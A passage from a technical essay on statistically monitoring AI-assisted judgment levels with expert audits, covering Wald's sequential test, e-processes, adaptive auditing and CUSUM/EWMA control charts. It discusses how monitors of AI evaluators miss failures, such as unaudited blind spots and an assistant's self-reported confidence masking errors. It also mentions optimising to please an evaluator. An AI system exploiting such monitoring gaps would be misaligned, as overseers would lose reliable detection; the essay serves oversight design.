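Expert audits come in slowly. At ten chapter audits a week, 200 would take 20 weeks. If the chapter judgments are very poor, the overseers would like to know after 40 audits, and if the judgments are good, the experts could move to another level early. The overseers will therefore check the counts as audits come in, so they need a test that stays valid under repeated checks.

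### Why rerunning an ordinary test inflates false alarms

An ordinary test keeps its 5% false-alarm risk only if the overseers run it once, at a sample size they fixed beforehand. Suppose a level's true disagreement rate is exactly the 14% limit, and the overseers rerun the exact test from the last section after every audit. They would raise an alarm if the first two audits were both disagreements, or after three disagreements within the first 6 audits, four within 10, five within 15 or six within 19. Each of these tests has a false-alarm risk of at most 5% by itself. But the chance of at least one false alarm is 6.9% after 10 audits, 8.8% after 15 and 9.8% after 20, and it keeps rising.

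Looking less often reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a test has exactly a 5% risk of a false alarm at each look, the total risk is about 13% after five evenly spaced looks and about 17% after ten. If audits continue without limit, a level at exactly 14% will eventually set off an alarm.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) recounts that statisticians have warned since at least the 1940s against checking whether results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data. William Feller noticed the problem in research on extra-sensory perception in 1940, and Francis Anscombe later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The warnings had little effect. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to doing it. Automated monitoring makes the same mistake easy, and a later section discusses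 rolling z-tests with a 75% false-alarm rate.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, lets the overseers check after every audit. They choose in advance a disagreement rate they would accept, here 14%, and one they would not, here 22%. If experts err 5% of the time, these rates correspond to true error rates of 10% and about 19%.

After each audit, the overseers calculate how much more probable the results so far would be at 22% than at 14%. The logarithm of this ratio is a running score. With $d$ disagreements in $n$ audits, it is

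$$S_n = d\,\ln\frac{0.22}{0.14} + (n-d)\,\ln\frac{0.78}{0.86},$$

so each disagreement adds 0.452 and each agreement subtracts 0.098. Let $\alpha$ be the risk of rejecting a level that is at 14%, and $\beta$ the risk of accepting one that is at 22%. The overseers continue as long as the score stays between

$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

With both risks at 5%, the boundaries are −2.94 and +2.94. The overseers declare the level unacceptable at the upper boundary and acceptable at the lower one.

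They can also run the test by counting disagreements. After $n$ audits, they stop and reject the level if there are at least $0.178n + 5.36$ disagreements, and stop and accept it if there are at most $0.178n - 5.36$. After 100 audits, for example, they reject the level if there are 24 or more disagreements and accept it if there are 12 or fewer. They can accept a level after 31 audits at the earliest, if none finds a disagreement, and reject it after seven at the earliest, if all of them do.

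The expected number of audits is roughly the score's expected final value divided by its expected change per audit. If the true rate is 14%, the score falls by an average of 0.0207 per audit. It ends near −2.94 in 95% of cases and near +2.94 in the other 5%, for an average of −2.65, so the test takes about 128 audits. If the true rate is 22%, the score rises by an average of 0.0233 per audit and the test takes about 114 audits. A fixed-size test with the same two risks needs about 245.

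Wald's boundaries are approximate because the score usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) explains that the boundaries guarantee only that the two risks add up to no more than 10%, and that either one could be as high as 5.3%. Moving the boundaries to $\ln\beta$ and $\ln(1/\alpha)$, or ±3.00, keeps each risk at or below 5%. The expected numbers of audits rise only to about 131 and 116, so overseers who must defend their error rates should use these wider boundaries.

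Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or smaller risks uses fewer audits on average at either of the two chosen rates. The proof doesn't cover rates between them.

### When the true rate lies between the two

A real level will seldom be at exactly 14% or 22%. Wald's approximations also give the test's behaviour at other rates:

| True disagreement rate | Chance that the test rejects the level | Expected audits |
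|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 69 |
| 14% | 5% | 128 |
| 16% | 21% | 177 |
| 17.8% | 50% | 196 |
| 20% | 83% | 158 |
| 22% | 95% | 114 |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 44 |

At 17.8%, the effects of disagreements and agreements on the score balance out, so the score has no trend and either decision is equally likely. The expected number of audits is still below 245, but about one run in four would take more than that, and about one in twenty would take more than 500. The overseers can set a maximum beforehand and record the level as undetermined if the test reaches it. This adds no wrong decisions, since they make no decision in those cases.

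In the table, a level at 16% is over the limit, yet the test accepts it 79% of the time. Acceptance means that the audits fit a rate of 14% much better than 22%, but it doesn't show that the rate is below 14%. To certify a level in the stricter sense of the last section, the overseers would have to make 14% the unacceptable rate and choose a lower acceptable rate, such as 10%. The test would then take about 365 audits for a level at 10%, compared with 708 for a fixed-size test with the same risks.

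A rejection likewise doesn't mean that the rate is 22%. If the test rejects a level after 40 audits, experts must have disagreed with at least 13 of the 40 verdicts, or 32.5%. The observed rate at an early rejection tends to exceed the true rate because the test stops when disagreements have been unusually frequent.

### Scores for the running example

The table below gives the scores that the 200 audits at each level would produce. The last column uses the experts' error rates from duplicate audits. At levels 3 and 4, where experts err 15% of the time, true error rates of 10% and 19% correspond to disagreement rates of 22% and 28%, so 22% becomes the acceptable rate and 28% the unacceptable rate.

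| Level | Disagreements in 200 | Score if experts err 5% | Score with duplicate audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| 1 | 22 | −7.4 | −7.4 |
| 2 | 24 | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| 3 | 42 | +3.6 | −2.7 |
| 4 | 50 | +8.0 | 0.0 |

In a live test, levels 0 to 2 would probably have reached the lower boundary long before the 200th audit. The fixed-sample tests left these levels undetermined because they checked whether the rate is below 14%, which is harder to establish.

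As in the fixed-sample tests, the result for chapters depends on the experts' error rate. The score is above the upper boundary if that rate is 5% and just short of the lower boundary if it is 15%. Overseers who wrongly assumed 5% would have a 95% chance of rejecting a level exactly at their tolerance, and would do so quickly. They therefore need duplicate audits before they set the test's two rates. The corrected test is also slower, with an expected 264 audits at the acceptable rate and 250 at the unacceptable one.

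### Betting against a level

Wald's test requires the overseers to fix their stopping rule in advance. In practice they may want to stop because an expert left, or continue because a result was close. An *e-process* allows both. It is easiest to understand as a gambler's wealth.

The overseers start with one unit of imaginary money and bet against the claim that a level's disagreement rate is at most $p_0$, here 14%. Before each audit they choose the size of the bet, $\lambda_t$. Then the expert gives her verdict, $X_t$, which is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, and their wealth becomes

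$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left[1 + \lambda_t\,(X_t - p_0)\right].$$

The bet cannot be negative, and it must be small enough that wealth never falls below zero. With $\lambda_t$ at 0.664, a disagreement multiplies wealth by 1.571 and an agreement multiplies it by 0.907. If the true disagreement rate is 14%, the average multiplier is 0.14 × 1.571 + 0.86 × 0.907, which is 1, and at a lower rate it is below 1. So if the claim is true, the overseers cannot expect to make money however they vary their bets, and a large profit is evidence that the claim is false.

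The French mathematician Jean Ville put a limit on the chance of a lucky profit in 1939. *Ville's inequality* states that if the claim is true,

$$P\left(W_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{at any time}\right) \le \alpha.$$

Suppose the overseers stop as soon as their wealth reaches 20. Their expected wealth when they stop is at most 1, because the game never favours them. The probability of reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, since a higher probability would make their expected wealth more than 0.05 × 20 = 1. This means they can check as often as they like and reject the claim the first time their wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% risk.

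The guarantee holds whatever the reason for stopping. It also holds if the true rate varies from audit to audit, as long as each audit's chance of a disagreement, given the earlier results, is at most 14%. But the overseers must choose each bet before they learn that audit's verdict.

The multipliers 1.571 and 0.907 are the ratios 0.22/0.14 and 0.78/0.86 from Wald's score, so wealth under this bet is $e^{S_n}$. Unlike Wald's test, the e-process has no lower boundary. If a level's rate is 22%, wealth reaches 20 after about 129 audits on average. If the rate is 14%, the test usually never stops, and the overseers learn only that they have not rejected the claim. To accept a level as well, they can run a second e-process that bets against the claim that the rate is at least 22%. Stopping when either one reaches 20 gives Wald's test with the wider boundaries.

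### Choosing the bets

A bet designed for a rate of 22% works poorly when a level is only slightly over the limit, because wealth grows on average only if the true rate is above 17.8%. A level with a true rate of 17% is over the limit, but the overseers would probably lose nearly all their money.

One solution is for the overseers to put half their money on a bet designed for 18%, which grows whenever the true rate is above about 15.9%, and the other half on the bet for 22%. Ramdas and colleagues show that a weighted average of e-processes is also an e-process, even if they are based on the same data, as long as nobody chooses the weights after seeing the results. At a true rate of 22%, the second half alone would have to grow 40-fold to bring the total to 20, so the test would need at most about 158 audits on average instead of 129. But it will eventually detect a level at 17%.

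Another solution is to estimate the disagreement rate from earlier audits and bet accordingly. Fischer and Ramdas give a simple version that adds one imaginary audit with a result of $p_0$. After 3 disagreements in 9 audits, the estimate is (0.14 + 3)/10, or 31.4%. Without the imaginary audit, disagreements in the first two audits would make the estimate 100%. The overseers would then bet everything on a third disagreement. If the third audit were an agreement, they would have nothing left to bet and could no longer detect a problem at that level.

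Ville's inequality is slightly conservative because wealth usually jumps past 20, as the score does in Wald's test. Fischer and Ramdas increase the multipliers to correct for this. In simulations with normally distributed data, their method needed 3.4% to 11.8% fewer observations when the alternative was known, and 6.3% to 13.9% fewer when the test had to estimate it. The reduction was small for yes-or-no data, where wealth doesn't overshoot by much, so overseers can probably do without it.

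Researchers may gain more by accounting for the fixed size of a batch. Suppose they care only about 400 particular chapters and want to test whether experts would disagree with more than 14% of the verdicts, or 56. If the first 100 audits produce 20 disagreements, the other 300 chapters can contain at most 36 more without the total exceeding 56. The fair odds for the next audit are therefore based on 12% instead of 14%. Election auditors use the same method to check a reported result without recounting every ballot.

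### Confidence sequences

To estimate the disagreement rate as well, the overseers can run a separate e-process against every possible rate and, after each audit, keep the rates whose e-process has not reached a wealth of 20. The result is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each audit. With a probability of at least 95%, all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval guarantees that probability only at a sample size the overseers fixed beforehand.

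If they spread the stake evenly over all alternative rates from 0% to 100%, the calculation is short. After $d$ disagreements in $n$ audits, a rate $p$ stays in the interval as long as

$$(n+1)\binom{n}{d}p^d(1-p)^{n-d} > 0.05.$$

For the 42 disagreements in 200 chapter audits, the confidence sequence gives an interval from 12.5% to 31.6%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 15.9% to 27.2%. The confidence sequence is wider because it allows us to check the results after every audit. It therefore doesn't rule out 14%, although the bet designed for 22% would have grown to 35, enough to reject 14%. The confidence sequence spreads its stake so widely that much of it is on rates far from the truth.

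### Sharing the error budget among five levels

Five e-processes, like five ordinary tests, need a correction for multiple testing. With the Bonferroni correction, the threshold for each level rises from 20 to 100. The overseers can divide the 5% unequally, for instance with 3% for whole reports and 0.5% for each of the other levels, but they have to choose the split before the first audit.

The table below compares how many audits each method needs. Wald's test and the fixed-size test both have a 5% risk of accepting a level at 22%.

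| Method | One level, at 14% | One level, at 22% | One of five, at 14% | One of five, at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size test | 245 | 245 | 346 | 346 |
| Wald's test | 128 | 114 | 141 | 179 |
| E-process, bet designed for 22% | usually never stops | 129 | usually never stops | 198 |
| E-process, stake split between 18% and 22% | usually never stops | up to 158 | usually never stops | up to 228 |

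Wald's test needs the fewest audits if the overseers can keep to its rules. The e-process needs about a tenth more audits on a bad level but gives the overseers more freedom. On a good level, it can keep experts auditing indefinitely unless the overseers add the second bet. It is also slow to detect a change that begins late, because earlier bets have lost most of the money by then. The next section covers methods for that problem.

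If the overseers only want to know whether any level exceeds its limit, they can average the five e-processes and compare the average with 20. The average reaches 20 by the time any one of them reaches 100, so this test is never slower than the Bonferroni version, but it doesn't identify the failing level. In the running example, with experts who err 5% of the time, wealth after 200 audits would be about 35 for chapters and over 2,800 for whole reports, which puts the average far above 20. With separate thresholds of 100, whole reports would fail and chapters would not, unless the chapters' wealth had reached 100 earlier.

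### Shifting audits toward a suspicious level

Once chapters start to look bad, the overseers will want to audit more of them, and they can do so without harming the tests as long as they still draw the chapters at random. Each level's e-process changes only when an expert audits an item at that level, so using earlier results to decide to audit ten more chapters affects how quickly the chapter test finishes but not its false-alarm risk.

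Auditors need to be more careful if they favour suspicious items within a level. The chance of auditing an item must depend only on what they know before the audit, such as earlier verdicts, the item's subject, or an AI judge's score for it. If an expert skims several chapters and audits the one that looks worst, her selection depends on the verdict she is about to give. No weighting can correct for this, because nobody knows how likely she was to pick each chapter.

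Each item must also have a chance above zero. If $\pi_t$ is the chance of auditing item $t$ and $R_t$ is 1 if the audit takes place and 0 if it doesn't, the overseers can update their wealth by

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left[1 + \lambda_t\,\frac{R_t}{\pi_t}\,(X_t - p_0)\right].$$

Dividing by $\pi_t$ cancels the effect of the selection on average, as it does in the weighted disagreement rate. But an item with no chance of an audit never contributes, however large the weights on the others. Very small chances force the overseers to bet less. If the smallest chance is 5%, $\lambda_t$ has to stay below about 0.36, or a single agreement could bankrupt them. This is about half the bet used above, so evidence accumulates more slowly.

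The November 2026 paper *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* develops this idea into a complete method, AAELI. Several cheap AI judges assess every item. After about 30 random audits, a statistical model uses the judges' outputs to predict each item's human label and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. AAELI then gives items with more uncertain predictions a higher chance of being audited, keeps every item's chance at or above a fixed minimum, and computes a confidence sequence for the average human label.

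The researchers tested it on three collections of human labels. They measured how many labels each method needed to narrow the confidence sequence to a width of 10 percentage points:

| Quantity estimated | AAELI | Next-best method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between an AI judge and people who compared chatbot answers | about 870 | about 1,100 | 21% |
| Average political leaning of news articles | 483 | 566 | 15% |
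| Share of headlines that contain misinformation | 616 | 742 | 17% |

Across target widths, the savings were roughly 10% to 25%. Part of the savings comes from how AAELI combines the judges' outputs rather than how it chooses items to audit. In a simulation that changed only the choice of items, AAELI needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform random auditing. Auditing the items on which the AI judges were undecided worked about as well as uniform auditing, but auditing those on which they disagreed with each other was markedly worse. This last result matters because disagreement between AI judges is an obvious way for overseers to choose items.

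AAELI assumes that items and their labels come from an unchanging distribution and that the human labels contain no errors, and neither assumption is safe in a recursive evaluation. The AI system that writes the reports and the assistants that help to judge them may both change from month to month, in which case there is no single average to estimate. The experts' errors would also remain in the result. AAELI is designed to estimate one average precisely, whereas the overseers want to know which of five levels exceeds its limit. Its selection rule is probably more useful to them for choosing items within a level than for choosing between levels.

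### What happens to a level that is rarely audited

A monitor can miss a failure despite plenty of data if the data come from the wrong place. Schultzberg (2026) shows this in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* by simulating how a company releases changes to an AI product. The company scores each change with an automatic evaluation, releases those that gain at least 2.9 percentage points, drops those that lose more than 3.0, and tests the rest on users. The user tests correspond to expert audits because they show whether a change really helped.

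In the simulation, 150 proposed changes arrive in each period. From the seventh period on, once a change improves the true evaluation result by more than 2 points, further improvement makes the product worse for users. This happens in practice when developers learn to please an evaluator instead of the people it represents. The company keeps releasing about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them fail to help users, although its rule was meant to keep that share to 10%.

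A monitor that used the ordinary user tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs and raised a false alarm before the change in 4.7%, so it was practically useless. The changes that caused the harm skipped the user tests. In the model, about 80% of proposed changes go to user tests, or around 120 per period, but these are the ones with middling scores. Only a few of them were affected, and those were tested because measurement noise had lowered their scores.

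Schultzberg then had the company test a random 40% of the changes that it would otherwise have released without a test. The same kind of monitor detected the problem from these results in 96% of runs, typically 3.5 periods after it began. At 19 releases per period, this required only about eight extra tests. The false-alarm rate was 2.5%, below the intended limit of 5%, although Schultzberg notes that the formal guarantee doesn't hold because the simulation re-estimated its model in every period.

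He also proves that more data from the middle cannot solve the problem in general. Whatever the user tests show, they are consistent with any failure rate from 0% to 100% among the untested releases, unless we assume that the same relationship holds in both regions. The simulation is about product changes, not levels of judgment, but the argument carries over directly. Without a similar assumption, thousands of sentence audits put no limit on the error rate for whole reports.

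The overseers can easily create such a blind spot by accident. In the running example, only one of the 745 judgments in each report is about the report as a whole. The e-process needs 129 whole-report audits on average to detect a 22% disagreement rate, so if the overseers draw audits at random from all judgments, they will need about 96,000 audits. Even with ten whole-report audits a month, detection would take about 13 months, or 20 months with the threshold of 100. A disagreement rate of 50% would take less than two months to detect with the lower threshold and less than three with the higher one. A level may have no alarm only because it has had too few audits, so the overseers should report how long their current rate of auditing would take to detect a failure of a given size at each level.

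If the overseers stop auditing a level once Wald's test has accepted it, they create another blind spot, like the company with its untested releases. They can move most of the experts elsewhere, but they have to keep some random audits going at every level.

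## Control charts for levels that change over time

A sequential test treats all the audits of a level as evidence about one fixed disagreement rate. This works well if the level has been consistently good or consistently bad since auditing began. But a good level can become bad later, and then the test takes longer to detect the change because of the many good audits before it. To find out whether a level has become worse, the overseers need a control chart, which compares recent audits of the level with earlier ones.

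At level 1, for example, experts disagreed with 22 of 200 paragraph verdicts, or 11%, and the overseers want to know quickly if this disagreement rate doubles to 22%. If experts err 5% of the time, the error rate of assisted judgments would then have risen from about 7% to about 19%.

### Common causes, special causes and the baseline

Walter Shewhart drew the first control chart in 1924 for telephone manufacturing at AT&T. He distinguished *common causes* of variation, which are always present even when nothing is wrong, from *special causes*, also called assignable causes, which are specific changes. For paragraph audits, common causes include chance in sampling and the usual mix of easy and hard paragraphs, while a new version of the assistant would be a special cause. Overseers who investigate every bad week will mostly be investigating common causes, so a chart marks how far results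 can vary before a special cause becomes the more likely explanation.

Charting has two phases. In the *baseline period*, while the overseers believe the level is stable, they collect audits and estimate its usual rate. In the *monitoring period*, they compare new audits with that estimate. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) used deaths after heart surgery at a British hospital in 1992 and 1993 as the baseline and charted operations from 1994 onwards.

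A chart won't flag a level that was poor all along, so the overseers still have to test each level against its tolerance.

### The Shewhart p-chart

For a p-chart, the overseers group audits into batches of $n$ and plot each batch's disagreement rate. With a baseline rate of $p_0$, the usual limits are three standard deviations from it:

$$p_0 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}.$$

With an 11% baseline and batches of 50, the upper limit is 24.3%, so a batch signals if it contains at least 13 disagreements. Because the lower limit is negative, no batch can signal an improvement.

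If the rate doubles to 22%, a batch has only a 30% chance of signalling. The change goes unnoticed for three batches in a row about 35% of the time, because each batch is tested separately. Several successive batches with 11 or 12 disagreements count for no more than one such batch.

A chart's *average run length* is the expected number of observations before it signals. It should be long while the level is stable, when every signal is a false alarm, and short after the level changes. On average, this p-chart takes about 418 batches (20,900 audits) to signal at 11%, and 3.4 batches (about 170 audits) at 22%.

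Users of p-charts often add rules for suspicious patterns, such as eight points in a row above the centre line. These rules make the chart more sensitive, but *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) notes that each extra rule also adds false alarms.

### The Bernoulli CUSUM

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence over from one audit to the next. As in Wald's test, each audit adds a log-likelihood score, here for a bad rate $p_1$ against the baseline $p_0$:

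$$W_t = \begin{cases}\ln(p_1/p_0) & \text{if the expert disagrees}\\[2pt] \ln\big((1-p_1)/(1-p_0)\big) & \text{if she agrees.}\end{cases}$$

Unlike Wald's score, the sum can't fall below zero:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + W_t), \qquad C_0 = 0.$$

The chart signals when $C_t$ reaches a limit $h$. Because of the reset, a level's long good record does not delay the signal after a later decline.

For 11% and 22%, a disagreement adds 0.693 and an agreement subtracts 0.132. The ratio is close to 5 to 1, so the overseers can add 5 points for a disagreement, subtract 1 for an agreement, and keep the chart by hand. The rounded scores are exact for a bad rate of 23.6% instead of 22%, which makes little practical difference.

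Suppose they set the limit at 31 points and the next 38 audits go like this:

| Audits | Disagreements | Agreements | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 to 11 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 12 to 20 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| 21 to 30 | 3 | 7 | 23 |
| 31 to 38 | 3 | 5 | 33 |

The first three agreements leave the score at zero instead of −3. The disagreement at audit 4 raises the score, and five agreements bring it back to zero. From audit 12 on, disagreements come too often for the agreements to cancel them, and the score passes 31 at audit 38. A p-chart would not yet have completed its first batch by then. The score was last at zero after audit 11, which suggests the change happened around that audit.

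### The EWMA chart

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives each audit less weight as it gets older. With $X_t$ equal to 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement,

$$Z_t = \lambda X_t + (1-\lambda) Z_{t-1}, \qquad Z_0 = p_0.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.02, an audit's weight halves after 34 more audits. While the level is stable, the long-run standard deviation of $Z_t$ is $\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)\,\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$, or 3.1 points here. A three-standard-deviation limit is then 20.4%, which the EWMA passes at audit 36 in the sequence above. The EWMA is also easy to interpret because it estimates the current disagreement rate.

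The choice of $\lambda$ matters a great deal. At 0.05, the limit would be 26%, so an EWMA that had settled around 22% would signal only when chance variation pushed it higher. A limit of three standard deviations is only a starting point, because yes-or-no data are skewed and the formula doesn't give the average run length. *Monitoring of process and risk-adjusted medical outcomes using a multi-stage MEWMA chart* (Ayad and Sibanda, 2020) uses simulation to set the limit of a chart for maternity care, so that it would signal once in 200 observations on average if nothing changed.

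### Comparing average run lengths

A chart can always detect changes sooner if its users accept more false alarms, so a fair comparison holds the false-alarm interval constant. The table gives average run lengths, measured in audits, for two pairs of charts with nearly equal false-alarm intervals. These run lengths apply when the change comes at the start of a batch and the CUSUM score is zero.

| True disagreement rate | p-chart, 13 of 50 | CUSUM, limit 44 | p-chart, 11 of 50 | CUSUM, limit 31 |
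|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (no change) | 20,900 | 20,900 | 2,740 | 2,780 |
| 16% | 1,050 | 550 | 300 | 260 |
| 22% | 170 | 117 | 90 | 77 |
| 33% | 56 | 44 | 52 | 31 |

The CUSUM is faster throughout, though its advantage for rises to 16% or 22% is smaller at the lower limits. At 50 paragraph audits a month, a false alarm every 20,900 audits means one every 35 years, far rarer than the overseers need. With a limit of 31, the CUSUM gives a false alarm every four to five years and detects a doubling in about seven weeks.

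Theory favors the CUSUM when the rates before and after the change are known. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) recount in *E-detectors* that no chart with the same average run length then has a shorter worst-case average delay. An EWMA can be faster in other cases, such as when the new rate isn't the one the CUSUM was designed for.

Simulations with medical data differ on which chart is best. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* found that an EWMA gave feedback significantly earlier than a p-chart or a Bernoulli CUSUM and was easier to interpret than the CUSUM. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* cites Neuburger and colleagues' comparison of four charts, which found the CUSUM effective at quickly detecting rises in adverse events. For a team that has decided which rise it wants to catch, I would start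 with the CUSUM.

### Adjusting for difficult items

A chart can also signal because the items have become harder. Suppose experts usually disagree with 6% of verdicts on easy paragraphs and 31% on technical ones, and one paragraph in five is technical, so the overall rate is 11%. If half the paragraphs become technical, the overall rate rises to 18.5% even though the judges are no worse on either kind. The CUSUM with a limit of 31 would then signal after about 140 audits on average.

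Surgeons have the same problem with high-risk patients. In the hospital that Steiner and colleagues studied, the estimated risk of death ranged from 2.5% for the healthiest patients to 86% for the sickest. Their solution was to give each operation a score that depends on the patient's own risk $p_t$, which a logistic regression on the baseline data predicts from age, diabetes and other factors known before surgery. To detect a rise in the odds of death by a factor $R$, the scores are

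$$W_t = \begin{cases}\ln R - \ln(1-p_t+R\,p_t) & \text{if the patient dies}\\[2pt] -\ln(1-p_t+R\,p_t) & \text{if the patient survives.}\end{cases}$$

With $R$ at 2, the death of a patient in the lowest risk group adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient with about a 54% risk, a death adds 0.26 and a survival subtracts 0.43. Deaths and survivals both count for more when they are unexpected.

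A rise in the disagreement rate for the paragraphs from 11% to 22% multiplies the odds of disagreement by 2.28. A disagreement would add 0.75 to the score for an easy paragraph and 0.49 for a technical one, while an agreement would subtract 0.07 for an easy paragraph and 0.33 for a technical one. A shift towards technical paragraphs would no longer raise the score by itself.

Without the adjustment, the trainee surgeons looked much better than their colleagues. 2.5% of their patients died, compared with 6.6% overall. This was because they received simpler cases, and when an operation went badly wrong, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record. Overseers who let an assistant pass its hardest paragraphs to a person would make the assistant look better than it is in the same way.

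Steiner and colleagues also warn against risk factors that depend on the surgeon's judgment. A surgeon who rates every patient as high-risk will appear to do better than predicted. The assistant's own confidence would be a bad risk factor in a recursive evaluation for the same reason. If a new version rated more paragraphs as difficult and also got more of them wrong, the adjustment would hide the extra errors. A paragraph's subject and its number of sources are safer choices because they don't depend on the assistant.

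Medical statisticians have extended the idea from surgery to many other outcomes, but the case for applying it to levels of AI evaluation rests on argument. This use requires enough baseline audits to estimate how difficulty affects disagreement, and 22 disagreements are enough to estimate the effects of only one or two factors.

### Small counts, clustered errors and uncertain baselines

Three-standard-deviation limits come from the normal distribution, in which a value exceeds the upper limit about once in 740 batches. The approximation is poor when disagreements are rare. For a level with a 2% baseline and batches of 50, the upper limit is 7.9%, so 4 disagreements are enough to signal, which happens about once in 56 batches even if the disagreement rate hasn't changed. Overseers would do better to calculate the limit from the binomial distribution, or to use a CUSUM and set its limit by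 calculating the run length exactly, since neither method relies on the normal approximation.

At levels with few audits, a control chart can miss a large rise in disagreement. If experts audit ten whole reports a month and the baseline is again 11%, a monthly p-chart needs 5 disagreements out of 10 to signal. If the true rate doubled to 22%, the chart would signal in only 5% of months. No chart can make up for a shortage of audits, though a CUSUM can use each audit as it arrives.

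Batch rates may also vary more than the binomial formula predicts, which is called *overdispersion*. This happens when items in a batch share something that affects their verdicts. Suppose the overseers audit five paragraphs from each of ten reports, and the verdicts within a report have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the batch rate is then 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times the binomial variance. This puts the upper limit only about 2.5 standard deviations above the baseline instead of 3, and by the normal approximation false alarms become about four times as frequent. The overseers can avoid this by auditing one paragraph per report, as in the running example, or they can estimate the variation between batches during the baseline period and widen the limits to match.

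The baseline is an estimate from 22 disagreements in 200 audits, with a Wilson interval of 7.4% to 16.1%. If the true rate is 14% and never changes, the CUSUM with a limit of 31 will raise a false alarm about every 550 audits instead of every 2,780. If the true rate is 8%, the chart will be slow to detect a doubling to 16%, taking about 260 audits.

Chang and Ghafariasl give 100 to 125 observations as the standard guideline for setting up a chart. That may be enough for measurements such as the width of a machine part, but it is too few for yes-or-no audits. With 14 disagreements in 125 audits, the interval for the disagreement rate runs from 7% to 18%. The overseers could start with a provisional limit and recalculate it once they have several hundred audits. They could also use a *self-starting* chart, which updates its estimate of the baseline with each new observation, though it may count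 an early decline as part of the baseline.

A second CUSUM, to detect improvement, also helps. Steiner and colleagues ran one to detect a halving of the odds of death. If it signals, either the surgeons have improved or the baseline was too high. In both cases the chart for deterioration has become less sensitive and needs a new baseline.

### When to rebuild the baseline

A baseline describes one arrangement of judges, assistants, instructions and experts. After the overseers retrain an assistant, replace its model or rewrite its instructions, they can no longer use the old baseline to predict results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the prompt's wording or the model could shift AI labelling results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

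In Li's experiments, telling the same AI judge to be stricter lowered its average scores for summaries by 0.10 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the criterion. Only 26% of the summaries kept the same score for overall quality. Changing the model version instead moved the averages by at most 0.07. The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes the judgments.

A new assistant at one level also changes the material that judges at higher levels work with. After replacing the sentence checker, the overseers should also rebuild the baselines for total error at every level above it. New experts can require new baselines too, even if the evaluation stays the same. If the assisted judges err 6.7% of the time and the experts' error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the rate at which the judges and experts disagree rises from 11% to about 15%.

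If a new assistant doubles the disagreement rate to 22% and the overseers rebuild the chart with 22% as the baseline, the chart will no longer flag the failure. So they should first compare a fresh set of audits with the old baseline and the tolerance, and adopt the new baseline only if they are willing to accept the new rate. They must keep the tolerance the same even if they change the baseline.

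Teams should rebuild the baseline after known changes rather than continuously. tianpan.co's *Continuous Production Eval* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends a rolling seven-day baseline that recalibrates as traffic changes. Steiner and colleagues had already criticized surgical charts that similarly kept updating their standard, because small gradual changes can go undetected. If the disagreement rate rose by 0.25 percentage points each week, it would go from 11% to 22% in 44 weeks, yet each week would look almost the same as the one before.

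If the developers update the assistant often, the overseers may not have time to establish a baseline. At 50 audits a month, a baseline of 200 audits takes four months, which is too long if the developers replace the assistant every three months. In that case, the overseers can use the tolerance instead of the baseline, setting $p_0$ to the 14% limit from earlier sections. The chart will then detect a rise above the tolerance, but not a rise from 5% to 10%.

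### Two kinds of guarantee

Classical charts and anytime-valid tests give different guarantees about false alarms. A CUSUM with a limit of 31 runs for an average of about 2,780 audits before a false alarm, but that average doesn't guarantee that a false alarm is unlikely. At 50 audits a month, the chance of a false alarm within the first year is about 19%, and if monitoring continues forever, a false alarm is certain. With five such charts, one per level, the overseers should expect a false alarm roughly every 11 months.

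An e-process with a threshold of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it can be very slow to detect a late change. Suppose the overseers bet against the claim that the rate is at most 11%, at the same odds as in the CUSUM. If the rate is 22% from the first audit, their wealth reaches 20 after about 67 audits. If the rate rises only after 500 sound audits, their wealth has typically shrunk to about five trillionths of a unit by then, and they need about 600 more audits to detect the change. The CUSUM needs at most about 77 audits on average in either case.

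The overseers could restart the e-process every year and divide the 5% among the years, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The threshold would start at 40 and double each year, and each doubling would add about 14 audits to the delay at 22%. The lifetime bound would still hold, but evidence of a change in November would still have to outweigh the good audits since January.

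The better guarantee depends on what follows an alarm. One false alarm a year is acceptable in exchange for faster detection if an alarm leads only to an afternoon of checking, but overseers will want stronger evidence before they withdraw a level and everything above it. They could reasonably use a chart for early warning and a separate test against the tolerance to decide whether to withdraw.

### E-detectors

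The exact calculations behind the limits above assume independent audits with a constant 11% rate, and real audits may violate both assumptions. Shin and colleagues designed *e-detectors* to guarantee an average run length under weaker assumptions. An e-detector starts a new e-process at every audit, so one always begins close to the change.

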